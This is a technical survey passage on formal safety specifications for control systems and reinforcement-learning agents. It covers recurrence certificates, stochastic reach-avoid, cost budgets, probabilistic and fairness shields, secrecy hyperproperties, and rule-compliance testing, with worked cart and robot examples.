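The equation alone doesn't determine V. If every state is labelled "impossible", the target is empty, so the equation gives "impossible" again, even for a cart that could succeed. Sharpless and colleagues solve this with a discounted update that has only one solution, which they prove approaches the true value as the discount factor approaches 1. With several places to revisit, each place has its own value, and the values form a loop. The order of the places in the loop doesn't affect whether the task is possible.

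The method controlled two small drones and a Unitree Go2. Each drone had to keep visiting a location that moved after every visit, and keep returning to the Go2 to restock. Obstacles confined the Go2 to a central area, which the drones had to stay out of. The robots made their deliveries without crashing, and the Go2 learned to position itself near the drones' routes. This demonstration did not include a success rate. In simulation, the method had the highest success rate on this task and two others. However, a finite test can only count visits, so it can't confirm that they would continue forever.

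### Proving that progress cannot stall

In systems with infinitely many states, including all those with continuous positions and speeds, neither the deadline nor the elimination procedure is reliable. For example, suppose a turntable loses half its speed each time a mark on it passes a pointer. Its laps take 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, so the mark passes the pointer infinitely often, but no controller could make every lap meet a fixed deadline.

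The elimination procedure can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the cart can load any finite number of tokens before it sets off, and each visit to the charger uses one. The cart can then make any finite number of visits, so its starting state passes every round of the check, but it can't make infinitely many visits.

A proof of recurrence must therefore show that the system can't go on forever without visiting the target again. A Büchi ranking function, named after a type of automaton for infinite runs, provides a way to do this. In *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026) require that the function is never negative along a trajectory and falls by at least a fixed amount η at every step outside the target. If its value is 12 and η is 1, the system must be in the target within 12 steps. After a visit the function may rise to any value, so the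 gaps between visits can grow without limit. For the turntable, the time left in the current lap is such a function. The minimum decrease must be fixed because a cart that halves its distance to the charger at every step keeps getting closer but never arrives.

### Closure certificates

*Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) compares pairs of states to prove that a system visits some region only finitely often. This is enough to prove that the system satisfies any given formula of linear temporal logic. The user translates the formula's negation into an automaton that can visit its accepting states infinitely often only if the trajectory breaks the formula, then combines the automaton with the system and proves that these visits must end. Earlier methods used barrier certificates to show that the automaton never reached an accepting state, which is more than the formula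 requires.

A closure certificate is a bounded function K(x, y) of two states that meets three conditions:

1. K(x, x′) ≥ 0 whenever the system can go from x to x′ in one step.
2. If x′ is a possible next state after x and K(x′, y) ≥ 0, then K(x, y) ≥ 0.
3. If x₀ is a starting state, y and z are in the region, K(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and K(y, z) ≥ 0, then K(x₀, z) ≤ K(x₀, y) − ξ, where ξ is a fixed positive number.

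Together, the first two conditions ensure that K(x, y) is zero or more whenever the system can get from x to y. The third makes K fall by at least ξ with each new visit to the region. If K is never above 10 and ξ is 2, the system can visit the region at most six times, because a seventh visit would make K negative for a state the system reaches.

For example, suppose a battery holds up to five units of charge and loses one per step until it is empty. Let K(x, y) be y if y < x or y = 0, and −1 otherwise. This function meets all three conditions with ξ = 1, which proves that the battery is non-empty for only finitely many steps.

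Using pairs of states can also simplify an ordinary avoid proof. Murali and colleagues consider a system that can start at 1, 3 or 5 and jumps straight to 0, while 2 and 4 are unsafe. A polynomial barrier must change sign four times between 1 and 5, so it needs at least degree 4. The linear function K(x, y) = −y is a closure certificate for the same system. For every degree, they construct a safe system that has a linear closure certificate but no polynomial barrier of that degree.

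The drawback is that the function has twice as many variables. Software often searches for such functions among polynomials that it can write as sums of squares. Murali and colleagues estimate that a degree-4 search for a system with six state variables involves matrices of about 91 by 91, compared with 28 by 28 for a barrier. The method also checks a system whose controller is already fixed, so it can verify a trained agent whose dynamics are known, but it doesn't choose the agent's actions.

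If the search finds no certificate, the formula may still be true, because the right function may have a different form. Two variants from 2026 make success more likely by using several simple functions instead of one complicated one. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) uses one function for single steps, a second for two steps, and so on, with the last covering all longer paths. In their work on vector certificates, each function only has to stay above a weighted sum of the others, so different functions can prove progress in different parts of the region. To keep the search manageable, the user has to fix a table of weights in advance, whereas a single function needs only one number. Oumer and colleagues report that vector certificates sometimes succeed with polynomials of lower degree and in much less time. Their ranking functions, which depend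 on single states, were the fastest to compute.

### Which formulas the 2026 decomposition solves

So and colleagues define the class of formulas for which they can construct an optimal controller from linked values. It starts from three kinds of formula:

- a condition on the current state
- "always" applied to such a condition
- "always" applied to one or more "untils" between such conditions, joined by "and"

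Designers can then build longer formulas by putting any formula of the class after "until" or "next step", joining formulas with "or", or adding a condition on the current state with "and". The class has no general rule for joining two temporal formulas with "and", but designers can often rewrite the combination as a formula the class allows. For example, "eventually stay on the track's left half forever, and visit the charger infinitely often" becomes "eventually reach a point from which the cart always stays on the left half until it is next in the charger".

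So and colleagues also give a formula that has no equivalent in the class:

G( *clean* or F( *wash* and F *charger* ) )

With these labels, the rule requires that whenever the cart is dirty, it must later wash and then visit the charger, which is an ordinary requirement for a cleaning robot. The rule is difficult because it places a sequence of two errands inside an "always", and new errands can begin before old ones are complete. A designer could handle this by adding memory that records the current errand, and requiring that again and again the cart has either just completed an errand or has none outstanding. With the memory in the state, this is a recurrence requirement. The limit therefore applies to rewriting the rule without memory, not to what a controller can achieve.

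The controllers also assume that no disturbance acts on the system, and So and colleagues leave games against an opponent to future work. Sharpless and colleagues note that their equalities become inequalities when the score is an average over random outcomes.

### How much of this is still reach-avoid

Krasowski and colleagues limited their 2023 claim to specifications that don't translate "seamlessly". Sharpless and colleagues now have a program that takes a temporal-logic formula and produces the linked problems automatically, so the claim doesn't cover the formulas it translates. A defender could still say that these results confirm the claim, because the last step for a sequence, an any-order task or a parking task is an ordinary reach-avoid problem with an unusual target, the set of states from which the rest of the task can succeed. But as with added memory, this describes only the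 form of the final problem.

Some of this was possible before 2023. Oh and colleagues trace the use of reachability for signal temporal logic to a 2018 paper by Chen, Tam and colleagues. But *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks* describes earlier work of this kind as heuristic, and as finding only some of the states from which a task is feasible. So in 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that such translations were exact, but not to rule out exact translations.

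Recurrence is a better counterexample to the claim, because in a continuous system it may not reduce to any finite chain of reach-avoid problems. The target depends on the solution, so researchers needed a new equation or a proof that compares one visit with the next. In a finite system, recurrence can be reduced to a problem with a deadline, but the new problem can be much larger. On the cart's grid of 10,000 cells, the deadline guaranteed not to exclude any solutions is 10,000 steps, and adding a timer that long would enlarge the grid to 100 million cells.

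## Requirements on probabilities, averages and comparisons between trajectories

Recurrence is hard to enforce, but a single trajectory either satisfies it or doesn't. Some requirements can't be checked on a single trajectory, such as keeping a cart's crash risk below 1%, keeping its average energy use within a limit, or preventing someone who watches its speed from working out where it started. Designers can still convert many of these requirements into a form that control methods handle by adding information about other possible trajectories to the state or the value function.

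### Reaching a target with a given probability

Stochastic reach-avoid requires a high enough chance of success instead of certainty. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) defines its solution as the set of starting states from which the system can reach the target within time T, before entering the failure set, with probability greater than p. The designer chooses T and p. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) treats this problem as significantly different from reaching the target with probability one.

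The value function now gives the best achievable probability of success. It is 1 in the target and 0 in the failure set. In all other states it follows from the values one step later:

V(x, k) = max_u E[ V( f(x, u, d), k+1 ) ]

Here E is the average over the random disturbance d. It replaces the opponent's minimum in the worst-case recursion. When time runs out, every state outside the target has value 0.

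Suppose a stretch of ice lies between the cart and the charger. Each attempt to cross it has a 60% chance of success, a 30% chance of sending the cart back to its starting point, and a 10% chance of a crash. With time for one attempt, the value is 0.6. With time for two it is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, with three it is about 0.83, and with unlimited time it approaches 0.86. If the designer requires 80%, the horizon must leave time for at least three attempts. Under a worst-case analysis, the task is impossible because the opponent can always choose the crash.

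A single run can't prove that the cart meets or misses the 80% requirement, although a large sample of runs can give strong evidence. But success on each trajectory still means reaching the target without failing first, so adding a probability threshold puts the requirement only slightly outside the reach-avoid class. The method is older than the 2023 claim. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) traces it to a 2008 paper by Abate and colleagues and a later extension to reach-avoid.

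### Why "never" becomes unattainable

If noise leaves a system with at least some fixed risk of failure at every step, no controller can keep it safe forever. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of surviving n steps is 0.999ⁿ:

| Steps | Time at ten steps a second | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 0.005% |

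To survive 10,000 steps with a probability of 99%, the system would need a risk of about one in a million per step.

This happens only if the risk persists. If it started at 0.1% and halved at every step, the total would stay below 0.2% forever. Reach-avoid tasks have a similar advantage, because the risk no longer counts once the system reaches its target.

Many standard noise models, such as the bell curve, put no upper limit on the size of a disturbance. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that a system with such disturbances will eventually leave any bounded set, because one of them will be large enough to push it out in a single step. In an example from *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024), even the best action leaves a 30% risk of failure at each step, so the chance of surviving ten steps is below 3%.

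Worst-case proofs avoid this problem by assuming a known bound on the disturbances. A designer who can't justify such a bound has to choose a horizon and an acceptable risk. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires the controller to keep the probability of leaving the safe set within N steps below a chosen ε.

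*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) presented a barrier condition for systems with continuous random noise, which requires the average rate of change of the barrier function h to be at least −h. It also presented a theorem that any controller satisfying this condition keeps the system safe with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that the theorem is false.

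A condition on the average change in h doesn't guarantee safety. For example, if only random noise moves a point along a line and h is its position x, the safe set is x ≥ 0. On average h doesn't change, which satisfies the condition, but the point will eventually cross zero. Clark and Fan also derived a stronger condition that does guarantee safety with probability one. Whether a system can meet it depends on how quickly the push away from the edge of the safe set grows, relative to the noise, as the system approaches that edge. If the noise doesn't fade there, the push has to grow without limit, which no real motor can provide.

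### Averages and hard budgets

Many methods for safe reinforcement learning limit an average cost. They use a constrained Markov decision process, which is a system with random transitions in which every step has both a reward r and a cost c. The agent has to solve

maximise E[ Σ βᵗ r_t ] subject to E[ Σ βᵗ c_t ] ≤ C

where β is a discount factor, C is the limit and the sums run over all time steps t.

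Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every episode because the cart always scrapes a railing. Another has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 100 in the remaining 1%, when it wrecks the cart. Both have an average cost of 1, so a limit of 1 on the average cost allows both. A single episode with a cost of 100 doesn't show that the agent has exceeded the limit, since the average over all episodes may still be 1 or less.

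Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli explain in *SC2* (2026) that the usual training methods turn the limit into a penalty and adjust its weight as training proceeds. These methods' guarantees apply only in the long run, so the agent may exceed the limit during training.

A budget that every trajectory must respect is easier to enforce, because a running total shows when a trajectory breaks it. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget z to the state. Without discounting, it changes as follows:

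z(k+1) = z(k) − c(k)

The failure set is z < 0, so this is an avoid requirement. With a budget of 10, the requirement allows the policy that scrapes the railing and forbids the one that sometimes wrecks the cart. If training starts from randomly chosen budgets, a single agent can learn to act under all of them.

The budget can also change which physical states are safe. Suppose the cart has a limited supply of thrust and uses one unit for each 1 m/s change in speed. If it is moving right at 3 m/s with two units left, it can slow to 1 m/s but can't stop, so on a frictionless track it will eventually hit the wall, however far away it starts. When the cart is moving right, its state is therefore safe only if v²/4 ≤ 10 − p and v ≤ z.

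*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes such budgets from "anytime" constraints, which must hold at every step. The two differ if costs can be negative, for example if the cart exceeds its budget but then recharges and ends within it. The paper also cites results showing that planning under anytime constraints can be computationally hard. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that requiring a budget to hold with probability one can cause problems for dynamic programming, and probably for standard deep reinforcement learning too.

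### Low cost with a required chance of arrival

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, combine a probability with an average cost. Wherever the agent can complete a reach-avoid task with probability at least p, it should do so at the lowest average cost. Elsewhere, it should make success as likely as it can. They argue that a constrained Markov decision process can't express this objective.

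Their value function resembles the discounted reach-avoid recursion, with an average in place of the best or worst case. With the signs changed to match the cart's, it is

V(x) = min{ c(x), max{ r(x), β E[ V(next state) ] } }

The average is over both the noise and the policy's random choices. The safety margin c is again 1 outside the failure set and −1 inside it. The target margin r is 1 inside the target and negative elsewhere. Pan and colleagues prove that when V is positive, the probability of success is at least V.

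This bound can be much too low. On the stretch of ice, the true probability with unlimited attempts is about 86%, but V is only about 0.70 when β is 0.99. Most of the gap arises because a crash counts as −1 instead of 0. Discounting widens the gap on long trips, so a cart that is certain to arrive after 200 steps gets a value of 0.13.

During training, Pan and colleagues therefore divide V by the average discount on successful trajectories. This gives a more realistic estimate, but they point out that it is no longer a certified bound. So there is no proof that the trained agent reaches the threshold p.

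They set p to 50% and tested the method on simulated robots whose actions included 10% random noise. The second row of the table shows a simpler value function that is 1 in the target, 0 in the failure set and a discounted average elsewhere:

| Value function | Hopper reached target | HalfCheetah reached target |
|---|---|---|
| Margins c and r | 94.3% | 79.9% |
| Arrivals only | 32.2% | 43.9% |

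On the ice, the simpler function would give a tighter bound of about 0.84. But it provides no feedback until the agent first reaches the target, and both versions had the same amount of training. The margin r can vary outside the target, so it provides feedback on whether the agent is getting closer.

The choice of p also affected the hopper's behaviour. With p = 0, it hardly moved, because standing still had the lowest cost. For p between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the target at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose steeply and the success rate barely improved.

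Pan and colleagues report lower costs and higher success rates than the other methods they tested on these noisy tasks. Sauté did especially badly, which they attribute to its strictness when every step has a cost. However, they set the cost limit for the competing methods to the average cost that their own method achieved. An agent that must respect this limit in every episode has a harder task than one that may exceed it in some episodes, so the comparison is weak evidence about hard budgets in general.

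### Making a probability part of the state

A safety filter can't enforce a required probability just by applying it at every step, because it may reject actions that meet the requirement. Suppose the cart must avoid a crash with a probability of at least 90%, and an action leads to a calm stretch or a windy one with equal chance. The cart can always avoid a crash from the calm stretch, but only with a probability of 80% from the windy one. The action meets the requirement because the average is 90%. A filter that requires 90% in every state would still reject it, since the cart may end up in the windy stretch.

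Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by adding the promised probability to the state. The cart starts with a promise of 90%. After the action, the promise becomes 100% in the calm stretch and 80% in the windy one. In general, the new promises must average at least the old one, and the system must be able to keep each of them. The pairs of state and promise for which the system can keep the promise form a set much like a control invariant set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had earlier used similar constructions for simple avoid requirements and for limits on expected cost.

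The shield restricts the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. If one action carries a 20% risk of failure and another carries none, the agent may choose the risky one up to half the time when the required probability of avoiding failure is 90%.

The method covers part of probabilistic computation tree logic, a temporal logic with an operator P≥q that means "with a probability of at least q". Designers can nest this operator. The experiments used the formula

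P≥q( G P≥0.6( G *safe* ) )

with q set to 0.5 or 0.9. The inner part holds in states from which the agent will avoid failure forever with a probability of at least 60%. The whole formula requires that, with a probability of at least q, the agent only ever visits such states. A designer might want a human to take over in the others. A cart that passes through a state with a 50% risk of crashing and happens to survive has still left the permitted states, even though its trajectory contains no crash.

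Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the formula throughout training and that the best shielded policy earns as much reward as any policy that satisfies it. They tested the method on a media-streaming buffer, a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and two versions of Pac-Man. The shield's model of the larger Pac-Man has more than 100,000 states, even without the coins. They report rewards but don't compare the method with others, so the evidence for safety is the proof, which requires finitely many states and known transition probabilities. The shield also needs an extra number for every "always" or "until" in the formula.

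So requirements on probabilities can fit into a filter that checks one state at a time. The 2023 claim holds only if "state" excludes such promises.

### Running copies side by side

Secrecy can't be checked from a single trajectory, because it requires comparing that trajectory with others the system could have followed. Suppose a van sometimes collects cash from a bank, and an observer can measure its speed but not its position. The van's starting point stays secret if, for every trip from the bank, the van could have made a trip from somewhere else at almost the same speeds.

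In 2010, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on sets of trajectories. Ten years earlier, Schneider had ruled out enforcing such requirements with his monitors, because a monitor observes only one trajectory.

Self-composition turns some comparisons between trajectories into ordinary control problems. The designer runs two copies of the system and treats their combined states as a single state. For example, a rule might require that two carts that start within 10 cm of each other and receive the same actions always stay within 50 cm. In the combined system, this is an avoid requirement whose failure set contains all pairs of positions more than 50 cm apart. If the carts' starting speeds differ by 0.1 m/s, the gap can grow from 10 to 50 cm in four seconds, although neither cart's trajectory is a failure on its own.

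*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) credits Barthe and colleagues with using self-composition to check that secret inputs don't affect public outputs. The technique works directly when the rule covers every pair of trajectories. It uses two copies of the system, which doubles the number of state variables, so the cart's grid grows from 10,000 cells to 100 million.

Secrecy is harder to prove because it requires that for every trajectory there is another that matches it. The second copy of the system is then treated as a player that has to match the first. The usual proof chooses this player's moves one step at a time, without information about what the first copy will do later, so it can fail even when a matching trajectory exists.

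Adding copies makes it possible to compare more trajectories, but no fixed number of copies is enough for a limit on an average, because whatever the costs of a thousand episodes, the remaining episodes could still bring the average below the limit.

### Barrier certificates for secrecy

*Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2021) applies barrier certificates to the combined system. The requirement is written in HyperLTL, which adds "for every trajectory" and "there is a trajectory" to linear temporal logic. The method builds an automaton that accepts violations of the requirement, then searches for barriers that block every path to acceptance.

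They tested it on a van whose acceleration could vary within ±0.04 units and whose speed the observer could measure to within 0.15. The van has two state variables, so the certificate has four, and the software found a suitable polynomial in about 35 seconds. If the van has enough road, the result is also easy to prove by hand, because a second van that starts outside the secret area at the same speed and always accelerates like the first will look identical to the observer. The example therefore shows that the search works, but not that it can solve difficult cases.

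Their other test used a heating controller that had to keep a room between 20 and 25°C from a starting temperature of 21°C and from any start within half a degree of it. The software found a certificate in about 19 seconds. This requirement doesn't really need a comparison between trajectories, because it just means staying in the range from every start between 20.5 and 21.5°C.

The method assumes that polynomials describe the dynamics, and failing to find a certificate doesn't show whether the system meets the requirement. It verifies an existing system but doesn't design a controller. In verification, the second copy's inputs may depend on the first copy's trajectory, but a real controller has to apply the same rule to both copies because it can't observe a trajectory that never took place. Anand and colleagues explain that searching for a controller and a certificate together is no longer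 a convex problem, so their software can't solve it.

According to *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026), researchers have since used barrier methods to design controllers that preserve secrecy, and to do so from data instead of a complete model. *HypRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to hyperproperties.

*Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons between trajectories with probabilities. Its method uses two copies of the system, one that moves at random according to the noise and an imaginary one whose moves the method chooses. To prove secrecy, the method looks for moves that produce a matching trajectory. To prove that an observer can locate the system, it looks for moves that produce a trajectory that looks the same but ends far away. An automaton tracks the pair, which turns the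 requirement into a reach problem where the automaton must be in an accepting state at the end of a fixed horizon.

Cui and colleagues' example is a number x that shrinks by 10% at each step and receives a random push. An observer measures x² and must determine x to within 0.8 after ten steps. The observer succeeded in only 8.1% of simulations, because x² doesn't reveal whether x is positive or negative. A neural network trained as a certificate gave a lower bound of 4.09% on the success rate, about half the simulated rate. Cui and colleagues found no violations when they checked the network's conditions on a grid of points, but this doesn't prove that the conditions hold between the points. The system has one state variable and no controller, and Cui and colleagues leave controller design to future work.

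### Equal treatment of groups

Whether fairness requires comparing trajectories depends on how it is defined. One definition requires a bank to make the same decision about an applicant as it would if that person belonged to another group. This requirement is a hyperproperty because it compares two possible runs. If the bank instead has to accept similar shares of two groups among its next 100 applicants, the requirement can be checked from a single run.

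*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) enforces requirements of the second kind. Its shield checks each decision of a trained classifier and changes it if necessary. One version requires demographic parity, which limits the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. The shield needs four counters because it tracks, for each group, how many people have applied and how many of them it has accepted. The failure set contains the counter values for which the gap is too large when the horizon ends.

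Suppose the two groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points after ten applicants. After nine, the shield has accepted three of five people from group A and two of four from group B, and the last applicant belongs to B. Accepting this person gives both groups a rate of 60%. Rejecting them leaves B at 40%, 20 points below A, so the shield must accept the applicant whatever the classifier recommends. A person's outcome can therefore depend on who applied earlier.

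The shield assigns a cost to each decision it changes, to avoid unnecessary changes. It works backwards from the horizon to find the decisions with the lowest expected cost among those that guarantee fairness. This requires an estimate of who will apply and what the classifier will recommend. If the estimate is wrong, the shield may change more decisions than necessary, but its fairness guarantee still holds.

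Cano and colleagues tested shields on four public datasets, including data on credit and criminal justice. Without a shield, the classifiers broke the demographic parity limit in 44% of cases over 100 decisions. They broke the limit for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who deserve acceptance, in 65% of cases over 75 decisions. With a shield, the classifiers never broke either limit. Building a shield took one to two seconds.

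The guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy because it covers every run, including unlucky ones. If the first 99 applicants all belong to group A and the last belongs to B, group B's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%. The shield must therefore keep A's rate close to one of those extremes in case this happens. With a limit of 10 percentage points on the gap between groups, enforcing demographic parity reduced average accuracy by less than 9 points on every dataset, but enforcing equal opportunity reduced it by more than 50 points on the German credit data.

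Fairness in each period doesn't guarantee fairness overall. Suppose one person from group A and 49 from group B apply to the bank in the first period, and it rejects them all. In the second period, 49 people from A and one from B apply, and the bank accepts them all. Each period is fair, but overall the bank has accepted 98% of A and 2% of B.

Cano and colleagues therefore also built a shield that takes earlier periods into account when it is computed for the next one. In tests over ten periods of 50 decisions, it met both fairness limits in all runs. The proof for this shield requires enough applicants from both groups. That condition held in every case for demographic parity but in only about half of cases for equal opportunity. Reusing the same shield in every period, a simpler approach, met the demographic parity limit in 95.7% of cases.

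For a fixed horizon, then, group fairness is an avoid requirement with added memory, like the cart's charging deadline.

### Side effects and what would have happened anyway

A designer may want an agent to complete its task without changing anything else. Suppose a loose crate stands on a second track beside the cart's, and both the wind and the draught from the passing cart can move it. The designer can require that the crate always be within half a metre of where it would have been without the cart's interference. This is better than requiring the crate to stay where it is, because under that rule the cart would be at fault even if only the wind moved the crate.

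Self-composition can express this rule. One copy of the system follows the agent's actions, and the other follows a baseline policy under the same wind. The failure set contains every state of the pair in which the two crates are more than half a metre apart. If the filter can measure the wind, it can simulate the baseline copy as it runs and treat the result as extra memory. If it can't, it has to allow for every wind that fits its observations, which makes the rule stricter.

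The choice of baseline matters more than the mathematics. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a cart that is moving right, because without acceleration it hits the wall. Full braking would be more sensible. With a baseline that starts at the beginning of the task, the rule can also prevent helpful actions. If the wind would have blown the crate off the end of its track, an agent that stops the crate causes a large difference from the baseline. The designer can restart the baseline from the current state at every step, but then an agent could push the crate a long way, a few centimetres at a time, without breaking the rule.

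Small differences can also grow. If the cart delays another vehicle by a second, that vehicle may miss a green light and arrive a minute later. After an hour, the two copies may differ in many ways that nobody cares about, so the designer has to decide which differences count and for how long. The filter also needs a model of everything the rule protects, which even in this simple example includes the crate's position and speed in both copies.

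## Checking and training learning agents on whole trajectories

A safety filter must be able to check its rule before each action. Researchers can instead score the whole trajectory against the rule after a run ends. The recorded trajectory contains the history, so the state needs no added memory, and a simulator can replace the equations of motion. This works for any temporal-logic formula whose truth can be determined from a finite run. But a test covers only the trajectories that were run. Other methods use violations to train the agent, and some of these provide no guarantee that it will obey the rule.

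### An evasion rule for a robot

Krasowski and colleagues tried the scoring approach in the same 2023 paper that contains the reach-avoid claim. A small wheeled robot has to drive to a goal while an obstacle moves nearby. The robot sets its speed and turning rate directly. The rule applies whenever the obstacle is in front of the robot and the two would come within 0.4 m of each other during the next second if both kept their course and speed. The robot must then turn in a prescribed direction, at no more than 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second. The direction depends on where the obstacle is and which way it is heading. Once the robot faces at right angles to the straight line from its starting point to the goal, it may stop turning and drive away from the line. In temporal logic, the rule is

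G( *obstacle ahead* and *collision course* → *prescribed evasion* )

Rules like this matter in traffic, where other people need to predict an evasive manoeuvre. A captain who dodges to the unexpected side can cause a collision.

The method starts from a controller that already follows the rule, in this case one that steers the robot through a series of waypoints. It then has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the controller's commands and simulate runs from random starting states. If no run breaks the rule, widen the band of noise and test again. Keep the widest band that passes.
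2. Train an agent to add its own corrections to the commands, within the same band. Its reward depends only on how much closer it gets to the goal than the original controller would have.
3. Test the trained agent in the same way as the controller.

The third step is necessary because random noise mostly cancels out, while an agent's corrections can add up. Over 300 steps of 0.033 seconds, random errors of up to 0.01 radians per second typically turn the robot by about 0.2 degrees if the controller doesn't compensate. An agent that always corrects in the same direction can turn it by 5.7 degrees.

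Even so, the agent has little freedom. The final band allowed changes of up to 0.002 m/s in speed and 0.01 radians per second in turning rate, so in ten seconds the agent can gain at most 2 cm along the path. The rule probably keeps the band narrow, because it lets a robot that has finished its turn drift the wrong way by at most 0.01 radians per second, and wider noise would soon break it. After a million training steps, the agent mostly chose corrections at the edge of the band, which suggests it would have used a wider one.

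### What 50 runs can prove

In each test, Krasowski and colleagues simulated 50 runs and took the lowest score as a cut-off. This cut-off is misleading if fewer than 95% of all possible runs would reach it. For that to happen, all 50 sampled runs must have come from a group that makes up less than 95% of the possibilities. The chance of this is at most 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. In general, after N independent runs, the confidence that at least a share 1 − ε of all runs reaches the cut-off is at least

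1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε = 0.05 and N = 50, this gives 92.3%. So if the cut-off is positive, we can be 92.3% confident that at least 95% of the agent's runs obey the rule. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) also distinguishes the agent's risk of a violation from the chance that unlucky sampling in the test has hidden a higher risk.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the formula or the number of state variables, so it avoids the growth in cost that limits reachability analysis. But high reliability takes many runs. The table shows how many are necessary for 99% confidence, if none of them breaks the rule:

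| Share of runs that obey the rule | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| at least 95% | 90 |
| at least 99% | 459 |
| at least 99.9% | 4,603 |
| at least 99.99% | 46,050 |

The cut-off was 0.276 for the original controller, both with and without noise, and 0.221 for the trained agent. Any run that breaks the rule scores −1. Every other run scores the share of the distance to the goal covered plus the share of the time left. A robot that runs out of time after covering 22% of the distance therefore scores 0.22, however safely it drove. Because the score is not a safety margin, the lower cut-off doesn't mean that the trained agent came closer to breaking the rule.

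Learning may not have improved performance much either. Over 200 runs, the original controller averaged 0.76 and the agent 0.78, a difference small enough to be chance. On real robots, one run of the agent scored 0.114 and one of the original controller scored 0.089. Both scores are below the cut-offs, although the robots obeyed the rule. These scores don't contradict the bound, which allows up to one run in 20 to fall below the cut-off and covers only the simulated system.

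Scoring each run directly has a further drawback, which is that a new rule requires new runs. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) instead uses samples to estimate where the system can go, giving a tube of states that contains a new trajectory with a known probability. It then computes the lowest and highest robustness scores possible inside the tube, and can reuse the tube for other rules.

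They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay below 1.5 m, remain above 0.85 m after the first second, and never move and rotate fast at the same time. Using the tube, they proved that at least 90.9% of flights obey these rules. Scoring the flights directly raised this bound to 97.8%, but took 6.6 seconds instead of 0.4, mostly to generate new samples. The tube gives a weaker result because it also contains paths that the quadrotor would never fly. Both results assume that the starting states and disturbances follow the same distribution in use as in the test.

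### Whether the evasion rule needed this method

The evasion rule applies a single "always" to a condition on the current state and action. The line from start to goal stays fixed during a run, so the designer can store its direction as a constant instead of recording the robot's past headings. The rule is therefore formally an avoid requirement, and its failure set contains state-action pairs, such as turning left where the rule prescribes a right turn.

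The rule is even easy for a filter to enforce. The robot can turn in the prescribed direction from any state, so no allowed action can lead to a state where it can't obey the rule. The filter only has to compare the proposed turning rate with the allowed range. If the agent proposes a left turn where the rule prescribes a right one, the filter substitutes a slow right turn. As long as the filter has both positions and headings, this enforces the rule on every trajectory, including during training.

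Preventing collisions at the same time is harder, because the robot needs an action that both avoids the obstacle and turns the right way. The designer can use reachability analysis to look for such an action, considering only the turns the rule allows. But the robot and the obstacle have four state variables each, and eight are too many for a grid unless the designer simplifies the model.

Krasowski and colleagues have a point that barrier functions are hard to use here, since the rule switches on suddenly and standard barrier theory assumes that actions change gradually with the state. However, the rule in their example is still in the reach-avoid class.

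### Traffic rules at sea

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, enforce a richer set of rules by checking whole manoeuvres before the agent starts them. When two motor vessels are on a collision course, the international collision regulations usually require one of them to give way with a turn that the other crew can notice, and the other to hold its course and speed. With the time limits that Krasowski and Althoff chose, the formula for a crossing encounter is roughly

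G( *lasting crossing encounter* → F[0, 130 s] *clear turn to the right* and F[60 s, 200 s] *off the collision course* )

The brackets give the time window for each "eventually". These deadlines make the rule a safety property, but a filter needs memory to enforce it. A chart with six states provides this memory: one for when no rule applies, one for when the ship must hold its course, three for when it must give way in a particular kind of encounter, and one for emergencies.

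The agent chooses from 49 actions, most of which combine an acceleration with a turning rate. In a give-way encounter, a search first looks for turns that change the ship's heading by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds, then extends each one in steps of 40 seconds, up to 200 seconds. Assuming that the other ship holds its course and speed, the search accepts a manoeuvre if the ships don't touch during it and are no longer on a collision course at the end. The agent can then choose only actions that begin an accepted manoeuvre, and must continue with one of the accepted manoeuvres for as long as the risk of collision lasts.

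Because the other ship may not follow the regulations, the system also uses reachability analysis to compute everywhere that ship could be in the next three minutes. If this region overlaps the agent's predicted path, an emergency controller takes over.

The agents trained on artificial encounters, and the table shows results on 600 new ones, averaged over ten training runs:

| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
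|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Reward for obeying the rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Reward for obeying the rules, with checks added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Trained with the checks | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

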